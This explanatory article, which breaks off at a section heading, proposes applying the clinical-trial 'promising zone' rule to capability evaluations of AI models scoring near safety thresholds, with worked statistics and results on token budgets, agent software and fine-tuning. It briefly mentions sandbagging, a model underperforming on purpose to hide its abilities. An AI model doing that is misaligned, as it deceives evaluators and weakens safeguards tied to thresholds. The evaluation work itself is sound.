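# Adding elicitation effort when an AI model scores near a capability threshold: the promising-zone rule from clinical trials

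## Fixed test budgets, capability thresholds and interim looks

The promising-zone rule is a method from clinical trials for deciding whether to enlarge a trial already under way. Investigators look at the results at a set point and, if these are encouraging but inconclusive, enrol more patients than planned, following a rule they wrote before the trial began. If they keep to that rule, the chance of a false positive stays at its stated level. Evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities face a similar situation when a model scores just short of the level at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards, and they could use a similar rule to decide when to continue testing. The analogy is loose in places. The drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas an evaluator can get better performance from the same model by testing it differently.

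### What a threshold triggers, and what a low score means

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the fault in a virology experiment, and counts the successes. One attempt by the model at one task is a run, the counterpart of one patient in a trial. Each run has a token budget, the most text the model may read and write before the evaluator's software cuts it off. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

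The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ties the company's practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, so the results now matter legally too. Some models do come close to these thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that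 Astra, a model then in preparation, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A high score on such a test is fairly easy to interpret, provided the tasks had not leaked into the model's training data. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to engage with the tasks, or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers in the forum, counts checking for refusals and sandbagging as good practice.

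Or the test may have been too weak. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) say that scores can be lowered by tight token budgets, limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long working histories. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reports an example in *More compute, more capability*. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have correctly recorded that every model failed, but it would have missed that some could finish with a larger budget.

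Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. It covers the prompts, the tools, the token budget, the agent software that lets the model act over many steps, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Elicitation effort is the tokens, staff time and fine-tuning compute this work takes, which do not convert neatly into one another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

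### A small test with a look halfway

Chance is a separate source of error, and the one that trial statistics can handle. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on some set of tasks, and the evaluator plans 100 independent runs. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% will sometimes succeed on 55 of them by chance, so the evaluator needs a margin above 50% before declaring that the model has crossed the threshold.

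A hypothesis test supplies that margin. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true success rate is no higher than 50%, and rejects it only if the result would be rare were that hypothesis true. The cutoff for "rare" is a convention, typically 2.5% in drug trials according to FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US drug regulator's guidance on trials that can change course. With 100 runs, the lowest pass mark that respects this limit is 61. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would score 61 or more about 1.8% of the time, and 60 or more about 2.8% of the time.

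A type I error, or false alarm, is declaring that a model has crossed the threshold when it has not. Power is the chance of detecting a real crossing, and it depends on how far the model's true rate is above the threshold. If the true rate is 65%, the 100-run test detects the crossing about 83% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, it detects the crossing about 46% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator checks the score after 50 runs. This is an interim look, an analysis of the results so far, made before the planned end. It can raise the false-alarm rate only if the evaluator acts on it. Say the evaluator declares a crossing if the model has 33 or more successes at this point, a pass mark that on its own also respects the 2.5% limit, and otherwise carries on to 100 runs and applies the pass mark of 61. A model exactly at the threshold now has two chances to pass by luck, and the false-alarm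 rate rises from 1.8% to about 2.9%. The FDA guidance warns of this problem with two tests at the usual level. The standard remedy is a group sequential design, a trial with a maximum size and several planned looks, at each of which it may stop early. Its pass marks are strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2.5%.

An interim look also makes it possible to calculate conditional power, which is the chance that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the true effect. Conditional power depends a good deal on that assumption. In the promising-zone design, as Edwards, Walters and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A systematic review of the “promising zone” design*, the statistician assumes that the rest of the trial will follow the trend seen up to the look. A model with 31 successes in 50 runs needs 30 more from the remaining 50 to reach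 the pass mark. If its true success rate is the 62% seen so far, it has about a 67% chance of getting them.

### The fixed budget and the proposed rule

With a preset budget of 100 runs, an evaluator stops at 100 whether the model has solved 20 or 58. Both scores fall short of the 61 needed to show a crossing, so the evaluator records both as "threshold not shown to be crossed". But a score of 20 almost rules out a crossing, while a score of 58 is more likely from a model somewhat above the threshold than from one below it.

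Fixed budgets are useful for tracking how fast the field is moving. AISI has capped runs on its narrow cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens, knowing that the cap understates what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute can no longer calculate how long a task each model can handle. The cap also keeps results comparable across models. These reasons carry less weight when testing whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold, because an understated score can make a model that has crossed it appear to fall short.

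Developers already say they test models harder near a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that deepen as a model approaches a level of concern, and a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) moves to in-depth evaluation when preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. The promising-zone rule is a more exact version of the same idea. Mehta and Pocock (2011) proposed it in *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising* for the large, final trials before a drug's approval. The sponsor starts with a modest number of patients and adds more only if the interim result falls in the middle of three zones, which Edwards and colleagues call unfavourable, promising and favourable.

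When the proposal is applied to a capability threshold, the evaluator's next step depends on the interim score. If the score is far below the threshold, the evaluator stops at the planned budget and reports the result. If it is clearly above, the evaluator treats the threshold as crossed. If it falls in between, the evaluator adds effort by a rule written in advance, up to a cap, and then decides.

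With the 100-run test and a look after 50 runs, three possible scores come out like this:

| Successes in first 50 runs | Needed in next 50 to reach 61 | Chance if the rate so far continues | What the rule prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 38 | under 0.1% | stop at 100 runs as planned |
| 31 | 30 | about 67% | add effort, up to the cap |
| 36 | 25 | over 99% | treat the threshold as crossed |

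The cap is the largest sample or effort the rule may call for. Trial researchers usually set it by what is feasible and what they can afford, according to PANDA's *Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, an online guide to adaptive trials. What it buys can be considerable. A test planned from the start with 200 runs, and a pass mark of 115, would detect a model with a true rate of 60% about 79% of the time, against 46% for the 100-run version. (An extension decided halfway needs more care than a test planned at that size, because the evaluator has already seen half the data.)

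The last row of the table, the favourable zone, differs from the clinical trial design, in which a favourable interim result leaves the sample size unchanged and the final analysis still decides the outcome. An evaluator who declares at the halfway look that the model has crossed the threshold has in effect stopped early for success, and needs a stricter pass mark at that look to maintain the false-alarm rate. A score of 36 out of 50 would meet most such marks, since a model exactly at the threshold would score that high in only slightly more than one in a thousand tests. The evaluator does not have to stop, however, and can apply safeguards immediately as a precaution while the remaining runs finish.

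### Why this is not futility stopping

Stopping for futility is another interim rule that often uses conditional power, and it is easy to confuse with the promising-zone rule. It ends a trial when the results so far make it unlikely to demonstrate a benefit, which saves money and spares patients a treatment that probably does not work. It never increases the sample size. An evaluator who adopted only a futility rule would stop testing the model with 23 successes after 50 runs, saving half the budget, and would give the model with 31 successes the 100 runs originally planned.

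The two rules also affect the false-alarm rate, or type I error, in opposite directions. The FDA notes that adding optional futility stops to a trial does not raise this rate. Each stop only removes a chance to declare success. But ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international body that aligns drug regulators' requirements, warns that enlarging a trial in response to its interim effect can more than double the type I error if the final analysis ignores the change.

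A trial can combine futility stopping with sample size re-estimation. Lan and Trost proposed a procedure for this in 1997, and *Operating characteristics of sample size re‐estimation with futility stopping* analyses it. The trial ends if conditional power is low, continues unchanged if it is high, and increases its sample size if it lies between two preset levels. Stopping for futility prevents some false alarms, which can offset those added by increasing the sample size.

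Results in the unfavourable zone are generally harder to interpret for an AI model than for a drug. A drug with very poor interim results has probably failed, but a model may score badly because a tool was broken, the token budget was too small, or the model was sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly says that unexpectedly low performance can itself warrant more thorough testing. A score far below the threshold is therefore a safe reason to stop only if the evaluator has some reason to believe that the setup worked.

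### More runs or stronger elicitation

So far, "effort" has covered two different things. An evaluator can add runs, giving the model more attempts under the same conditions, or can strengthen the elicitation with a larger token budget, better tools or a round of fine-tuning. Statisticians developed trial methods for the first case. More runs reduce the uncertainty around a fixed success rate without raising or lowering the estimate on average, whereas stronger elicitation is meant to raise the success rate itself.

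Suppose the model with 31 successes in 50 runs gets five times the token budget for its next 50 runs and succeeds in 41 of them. The total, 72 out of 100, is well above the pass mark, but 72% is an average over two different tests, not the model's success rate under either budget. Which test should count depends on what the threshold is about. If it concerns what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the evaluator needs to match that attacker's resources, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, and the first 50 runs may have been the wrong test.

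Extra attempts can be either kind of effort, depending on how the evaluator scores them. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of runs. An evaluator who runs it five times and averages the results has added runs, and can expect a score near 20%. If another evaluator counts the task as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, they will record a success about 67% of the time. The second evaluator has strengthened the elicitation, even though both used the same number of tokens.

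## How measured capability changes as elicitation effort grows

When a model scores just below a threshold, the evaluator first needs to know whether more elicitation effort would change the score. That depends heavily on the task and the model. Most of the evidence is about using more tokens, and much of it comes from AISI, which has run models far beyond the usual token budgets. Studies of better agent software and fine-tuning are harder to compare with one another.

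### What larger token budgets added

AISI published its first detailed results in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security company Irregular each took a subset of their private hacking tasks and let models work on them for much longer than usual, up to 50 million tokens a run at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. A turn is one step of the model's work, such as running a command and reading the output. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so AISI also used a compaction tool, which let the models keep track of a longer history within that limit.

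Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The newest models, from November 2025, used the extra tokens better than earlier ones, many of which tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public leaderboard's 21,730 agent runs at about $40,000.

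AISI says it had enough runs to show that scores rise with budget, but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also says it could not separate the agent software's contribution from the model's, and that hacking might not be typical of other tasks.

In June, McFadyen and colleagues studied other subjects as well, using seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of the models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with the same agent software throughout. For the two hacking benchmarks, they reused AISI data on a partly different set of models.

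They applied three simple techniques everywhere. They raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million for hacking. They used compaction, which on the main benchmarks replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary once the run passed 130,000 tokens. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run instead of one. On the main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without.

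| Benchmark | Subject | Top of usual budget | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3M tokens | 10M | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16M | 30M | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points |

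The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets evaluators already use there. When AISI instead measured the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it found a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks.

For hacking, AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human would take) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models it tested, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. If a threshold were set at tasks that take an expert a working day, the token budget alone could determine whether a model crossed it.

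A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew roughly in line with the time a human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Tasks vary a lot around that trend, but evaluators can use it to quickly check a proposed budget.

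### Where extra tokens stopped helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

Even this plateau depended on how the model used its tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens across ten separate attempts and counted a success if any attempt passed, the average HealthBench result rose from 50% to 78%. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained only about 3 points, because each attempt on those tasks needs a large token budget to make progress.

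Older models often levelled off sooner. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors. Models can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, the oldest of the five models, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

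McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had flattened by comparing the score at the full token budget with the score at half that budget, then converting the difference into points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They called anything under one point weak remaining growth. By this measure, all ten models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. But the measure is sensitive to chance. One point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points per doubling, and on a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, that is one or two extra successes in 500 runs.

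The gain from a larger budget also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where a check already exists, such as running the code, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. An evaluator should therefore consider whether an attacker would get the same feedback.

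### Projecting a score to a larger budget

On its hacking tasks, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a model scores S₀ with a budget of T₀ tokens and gains b points per doubling, its projected score with T tokens is:

S(T) = S₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or 4.64 doublings, so the gain averages about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need about 2.8 doublings to gain 15 points and reach a threshold of 20%, which it would cross at nearly 14 million tokens. In a test capped at 10 million tokens, the same model would score 17.5%.

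That calculation uses a score from each end of the curve, but an evaluator deciding whether to use the larger budget has only scores from smaller ones. Suppose they give a model 100 runs of up to 8 million tokens, and it succeeds in 5 runs within 2 million tokens and 16 within 8 million. Its score rises by 5.5 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. If that rate continues, the model would cross the 20% threshold at about 13 million tokens and reach 30.5% at 50 million, almost exactly as in AISI's example.

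However, with only 100 runs, the uncertainty is large. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 16% to 45% for the score at 50 million tokens, and about 6 million to 150 million tokens for the budget at which the model reaches 20%. Both intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the curve stays straight. They would be wider if the runs repeated the same few tasks.

The curve cannot stay straight forever, because a success rate cannot pass 100%. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, followed ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks, fitted curves to the early scores and used them to predict the later ones. An S-shaped curve did better than a straight line in eight of ten task categories. Their preferred version had a typical error of 2.3 points, against 3.1 for assuming that the last early score would not change. That is encouraging, but they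 predicted only a little way ahead, for example from 8 hours of work to 12, whereas going from 8 million tokens to 50 million is a sixfold increase.

Zheng and colleagues also found that average scores kept rising even as fewer models improved. The share of models that made progress on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval they measured to 48% in the last. A curve averaged over several models may therefore be a poor guide to the one model an evaluator is testing.

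A straight line may overestimate the gains at very large budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. All four kept improving, but their gains shrank and eventually fell below those expected from restarting several times and keeping the best result. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than one long session or ten short ones. The study measured solution quality rather than success rates, so its results apply only loosely to a pass-or-fail test.

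The projection also depends on how a model solves problems. The simplest assumption is that each additional block of tokens gives the model an independent chance q of success, so its chance of success within K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested this formula on 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems. It worked well for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but its prediction for Claude Opus 4.8 was off by about 7 successes in 171 trials. Opus often needed more tokens to write out a proof after finding the main idea. The error fell to about 3 successes when the researchers separately measured how well Opus could finish a proof from a short hint and included that in the prediction.

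A single run is of little use for this kind of forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models and statistical methods could use the first 5–20% of an AI research agent's run to predict how far it would get. None did better than assuming that the agent would make no more progress. But when given the start of every run on a task, the best language model ranked the tasks fairly well by how much improvement remained (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect).

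AISI still considers forecasting from smaller runs an open question and is developing methods for it. For now, a projected score might be a reason to test further, but it cannot replace the larger test. AISI evaluates models at several budgets and reports how their performance changes. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown likewise proposes using performance-versus-compute curves and updating preparedness frameworks to reflect realistic high-compute use.

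### Choosing a budget

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the low point to find a budget that reveals capability without overspending.

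An attacker gets the best value for money where cost per success is lowest, but that point can come well before the model reaches a threshold. In AISI's illustration, if cost is proportional to tokens, the low point is at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. A success costs nearly twice as much at 14 million tokens, where the success rate reaches 20%, and about 4.5 times as much at 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the low point would not see the model cross the threshold. A serious attacker might be willing to pay more, because at $10 a run and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $33.

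Cost per success is therefore better for judging whether an attack would be affordable than for deciding when to stop testing. A "minimum informative budget", which AISI is still working to define, is better for deciding when to stop. Evaluators would raise the budget until the model's reach stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. If the score is still low at that point, the evaluator has better reason to think that the model lacks the ability, at least with that agent software.

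On some tests, perhaps including AISI's shorter hacking tasks, scores will not plateau within any budget that evaluators can afford. Evaluators can then report the score as a lower bound, along with the slope of the curve where testing stopped. They also need enough repeats to tell a real plateau from a run of bad luck, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool for deciding when they have enough.

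### Gains from agent software and fine-tuning

Changing the software around a model can matter as much as giving it more tokens. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published predictions in advance and then compared three designs of agent software on five models, using a set of general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best design scored 28 points above the worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest design also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the software.

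Other comparisons have found both larger and smaller effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 34-point difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two agent systems. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues added features such as structured tools, planning and helper agents to a basic coding agent, and gained 7.4 points with one model and 6.2 with another. However, compressing the working history could lower the score on tasks that involved building a whole program. More complex agent software helped mainly the weaker models on bug fixes, but only the stronger models could make good use of it on open-ended projects.

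An evaluator cannot add the gain from better software to the gain from extra attempts, because the two often overlap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used an AI coding agent to improve the software around several models. On a legal benchmark, this raised one model's score by 25 points when the model had one attempt at each task, but by only 3 points when it had 64 attempts and needed one success. Most of the 25-point gain came from more reliably solving tasks that the model could already solve in some attempts.

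Sometimes, however, more retries cannot make up for poor software. In one question-answering task, the model needed to look up a person whose name appeared in its first search results. The original software searched for the question again instead, and the model never found the right page in 128 attempts. Kim and colleagues report that with the improved version, it found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Even a perfectly flat token curve for the original setup would not have shown what the model could do, so it makes sense to read some failed runs before paying for a larger budget.

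There is less evidence on fine-tuning. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful tasks, to see what an attacker might achieve after downloading it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this improved performance, especially in biology, but left the model below OpenAI's o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even with this training the larger version did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The same improvement could have pushed a model that started closer to the threshold over it.

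## How the promising zone is set in a clinical trial

The promising-zone rule deals with chance, not with weak elicitation. Mehta and Pocock illustrated it with two drug trials, one of which tested a new drug for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as apathy and social withdrawal.

The investigators scored patients on the Negative Symptoms Assessment scale. They hoped the drug would improve the average score by 2 points more than the control treatment. Scores vary a lot between patients, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so a trial needs 442 patients, half on each treatment, to detect that difference with 80% power. But the investigators were not sure the difference would be as large as 2 points. A difference of 1.6 points would still matter to patients, but a trial of 442 would detect it only 61% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take 690 patients.

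They planned one interim look, after 208 patients had completed 26 weeks of treatment. By then, another 208 would have joined the trial but would not have a final score. Stopping then would therefore save very little, but there would still be time to recruit more patients.

### Conditional power at the look

The statistician calculates z₁ by dividing the interim difference between the two groups by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, z₁ will usually be close to 0. At the end of the trial, the result is significant if z reaches 1.96, the threshold for a 2.5% limit on false alarms. In the schizophrenia trial, a difference of 1.56 points at the interim look gives a z₁ of 1.5.

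The next step is to work out the conditional power, assuming that the effect seen so far is the true one. The formula, which Jiménez, Stalbovskaya and Jones (2018) set out in *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies*, is:

CP(z₁) = 1 − Φ( (z_α√n − z₁√n₁) / √(n − n₁) − z₁√(n − n₁) / √n₁ )

Here n₁ is the number of patients with results at the look (208), n is the planned total (442), and z_α is the final pass mark (1.96). Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

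The formula is easier to follow as a running total, which is z multiplied by the square root of the number of patients so far. To finish with a z of 1.96 after 442 patients, the trial needs a total of 1.96 × √442, or 41.2. If z₁ is 1.5 after 208 patients, the total is already 1.5 × √208, or 21.6, so the last 234 patients must add 19.6. If the true effect equals the effect observed so far, they will add 24.3 on average, with a standard deviation of √234, or 15.3. The expected final total is then 4.8 above the required total, or about 0.31 standard deviations, which gives the trial a 62% chance of success.

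Now suppose z₁ is 1.2, a difference of 1.25 points. Conditional power is then 39% if the true difference is also 1.25 points, 53% if it is 1.6 and 68% if it is the hoped-for 2. The statistician Ekkehard Glimm objected to relying on the observed effect because the calculation then uses it twice, as the result so far and as the forecast for the remaining patients. A lucky start therefore inflates conditional power twice. In the schizophrenia trial, the observed difference at the interim look has a standard error of about 1 point, much larger than the 0.4-point gap between the effect the investigators hoped for and the smallest one they cared about.

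Mehta and Pocock accepted that the estimate was unstable. They replied, in a passage Edwards and colleagues quote, that the aim is to recognise a promising result, which does not require a precise estimate of the effect. Hsiao, Liu and Mehta (2018) later avoided the problem in *Optimal promising zone designs* by calculating conditional power at the smallest effect worth detecting. This removes one source of chance from the calculation, but the sponsor must be able to specify that effect.

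### The three zones and the new sample size

Before the trial starts, the sponsor chooses a target and a minimum for conditional power, and a cap on the number of patients. In the schizophrenia trial, the target was 80%, the minimum was 36.5% and the cap was 884 patients, twice the number originally planned.

If conditional power at the interim look is at or above the target, the result is favourable and the trial continues to 442 patients. The trial already has a good chance of success, so extra patients would add more cost than benefit.

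If conditional power is below the minimum, the result is unfavourable. Unless the trial also has a futility rule, it still continues to 442 patients, but the sample size does not increase. Enrolling enough patients to rescue the trial would usually be far too expensive. With a z₁ of 0.8, for example, it would need about 2,700 patients to have an 80% chance of success.

Between the two limits, the result is promising and the trial grows. The new total is the number of patients that brings conditional power up to the target:

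n′ = n₁ + (n₁ / z₁²) × [ (z_α√n − z₁√n₁) / √(n − n₁) + z_β ]²

If n′ is larger than the cap, n_max, the trial uses the cap. The term z_β sets the safety margin and is 0.84 for a target of 80% or 1.28 for 90%. The fraction inside the brackets is how many standard deviations the remaining patients still need to contribute under the original plan. With a z₁ of 1.5, this fraction is 1.28. Adding 0.84 for the 80% target gives 2.12, and squaring that and multiplying by 208/1.5² gives 416. The trial therefore needs 416 patients after the look instead of 234, for a total of 624.

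The number of extra patients rises steeply as the observed effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of z₁. The results for the schizophrenia trial look like this:

| z₁ | Observed difference | Conditional power with 442 patients | Zone | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 points | 14% | unfavourable | 442 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 39% | promising | 884 (the cap; the formula gives 1,043) |
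| 1.3 | 1.35 | 46% | promising | 865 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 62% | promising | 624 |
| 1.7 | 1.77 | 76% | promising | 477 |
| 1.8 | 1.87 | 82% | favourable | 442 |

The weakest results in the promising zone get the largest increase in sample size. The sample size also jumps at the bottom of the zone, where z₁ is about 1.17. A trial just below that value stays at 442 patients, while a trial just above it doubles in size, even though their results are practically the same.

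The formula slightly overstates how much the extra patients raise the chance of success. It uses a final pass mark adjusted for the change in sample size, whereas Mehta and Pocock keep the ordinary 1.96, which is a little stricter inside the zone. With 624 patients and a z₁ of 1.5, the chance of success is about 78%, not 80%.

Sponsors tend to allow smaller increases than this. Edwards and colleagues found 30 trials that used or planned to use the promising-zone design. Among those that reported a cap on the sample size, the median cap was 50% above the original plan. The median first look came after 60% of the planned patients, and 7 of the 15 completed trials increased their sample size. Methodologists generally favour a late look because the effect estimate is steadier by then, but a very late look can delay recruitment while the investigators arrange the extension.

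### How low the zone can start

The schizophrenia trial's lower limit of 36.5% comes from a statistical constraint. Mehta and Pocock thought sponsors avoided enlarging trials partly because they had to use unfamiliar tests afterwards. They showed that the ordinary test keeps its stated false-alarm rate if the trial grows only when conditional power is above a certain level. Chen, DeMets and Lan had earlier put that level at 50%, but Mehta and Pocock found that it could often be lower, depending on the cap and the timing of the look.

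For a target conditional power of 90%, the lowest permitted values are:

| Cap, as a multiple of the planned size | Look after 25% of patients | Look after 50% | Look after 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With a target of 80%, the values in the first two rows stay the same. The schizophrenia trial had its interim look after 47% of patients and capped its sample size at twice the planned number, so its lower limit of 0.365 is just above the lowest value allowed.

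When the interim look comes halfway through the trial, the conditional power formula simplifies to 1 − Φ(2.77 − 2z₁). If the planned sample size can be at most doubled and the target conditional power is 90%, the promising zone runs from a conditional power of 0.36 to 0.90, or from a z₁ of 1.206 to 2.027. If the drug had no effect, the interim result would fall in that zone about 9% of the time. If the drug worked exactly as well as planned and the trial had 90% power, the result would fall there about 26% of the time, and more often above it, in the favourable zone.

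Statisticians still use these cut-offs. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a multiple myeloma trial, applied the promising-zone rule with an interim analysis after 67% of events. It cited the values in the top row of the table and set its own lower limit at 40%.

The sponsor can set the zone's lower limit higher than the table requires, but the trial will grow less often and lose some overall power. The sponsor also has to fix the cap before the trial starts. Edwards and colleagues point out that lowering it later can raise the false-alarm rate, because the zone's lower limit was right only for the original cap.

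Hsiao and colleagues use "promising zone" for any range of interim results in which the trial adds patients, including ranges that require an adjusted test at the end. They reject a narrower reading, in which some writers had come to use the term only for the range where the ordinary test remains valid. A sponsor willing to use an adjusted test can start the zone wherever the extra patients seem worth the money.

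### What the rule achieved in the schizophrenia trial

If the true difference is 1.6 points, the design performs as follows:

| Zone at the look | Chance of landing there | Power with 442 patients | Power with the rule | Average size with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 36% | 30% | 30% | 442 |
| Promising | 23% | 62% | 82% | 687 |
| Favourable | 41% | 87% | 87% | 442 |
| All results | 100% | 61% | 65% | 499 |

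Inside the promising zone, the rule adds about 245 patients on average and raises power by 20 percentage points. But fewer than a quarter of trials fall in that zone, so overall power rises by only about 4 points. The drug's effect is the same in every row, so a trial's zone depends on chance variation in the results from the first 208 patients. The rule doesn't help the 36% of trials that start badly.

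If the true difference is 2 points, as the investigators hoped, the rule raises overall power from 80% to 83%, and the trial enrolls 491 patients on average.

These gains are modest for the number of patients. A conventional trial with a fixed size of 499 patients would have about 66% power at a difference of 1.6 points, slightly more than the promising-zone design with the same average size. Jennison and Turnbull developed this kind of comparison into the best-known criticism of the method in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*.

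### The coronary trial and a futility boundary

Mehta and Pocock's other example is a drug trial in patients having a procedure to open blocked coronary arteries. The investigators counted deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures in the first 48 hours. They expected these in 8.7% of the control group and hoped the drug would cut that rate by 20%. A trial of 8,000 patients would have 83% power to detect a reduction of that size, but only about 57% if the reduction were 15%.

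Results arrive within two days, so the investigators can act on an interim analysis almost at once. The design therefore combines the promising-zone rule with group sequential stopping. The investigators analyze the data after 4,000 and 5,600 patients and can stop early if the drug is clearly working. They can also enlarge the trial at the second analysis if the result is promising.

A futility boundary can substantially reduce enrollment in a trial like this. Suppose the investigators also stop after 5,600 patients whenever conditional power is below 10%. If the drug has no effect, they will stop there about 85% of the time and avoid enrolling the last 2,400 patients, which reduces average enrollment by roughly 2,050. But if the drug cuts events by a fifth, the boundary lowers the trial's power by about 1.5 percentage points. The same boundary would have barely reduced enrollment in the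 schizophrenia trial, because 416 of the 442 patients would already have enrolled by the interim look.

Hsiao and colleagues give CHAMPION PHOENIX, a trial of the anti-clotting drug cangrelor, as an example of a design that allowed both early stopping and an increase in sample size. The investigators planned for 10,900 patients and looked at the data when 70% had enrolled. The result was favourable, so they did not enlarge the trial.

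### Why the authors focus on results inside the zone

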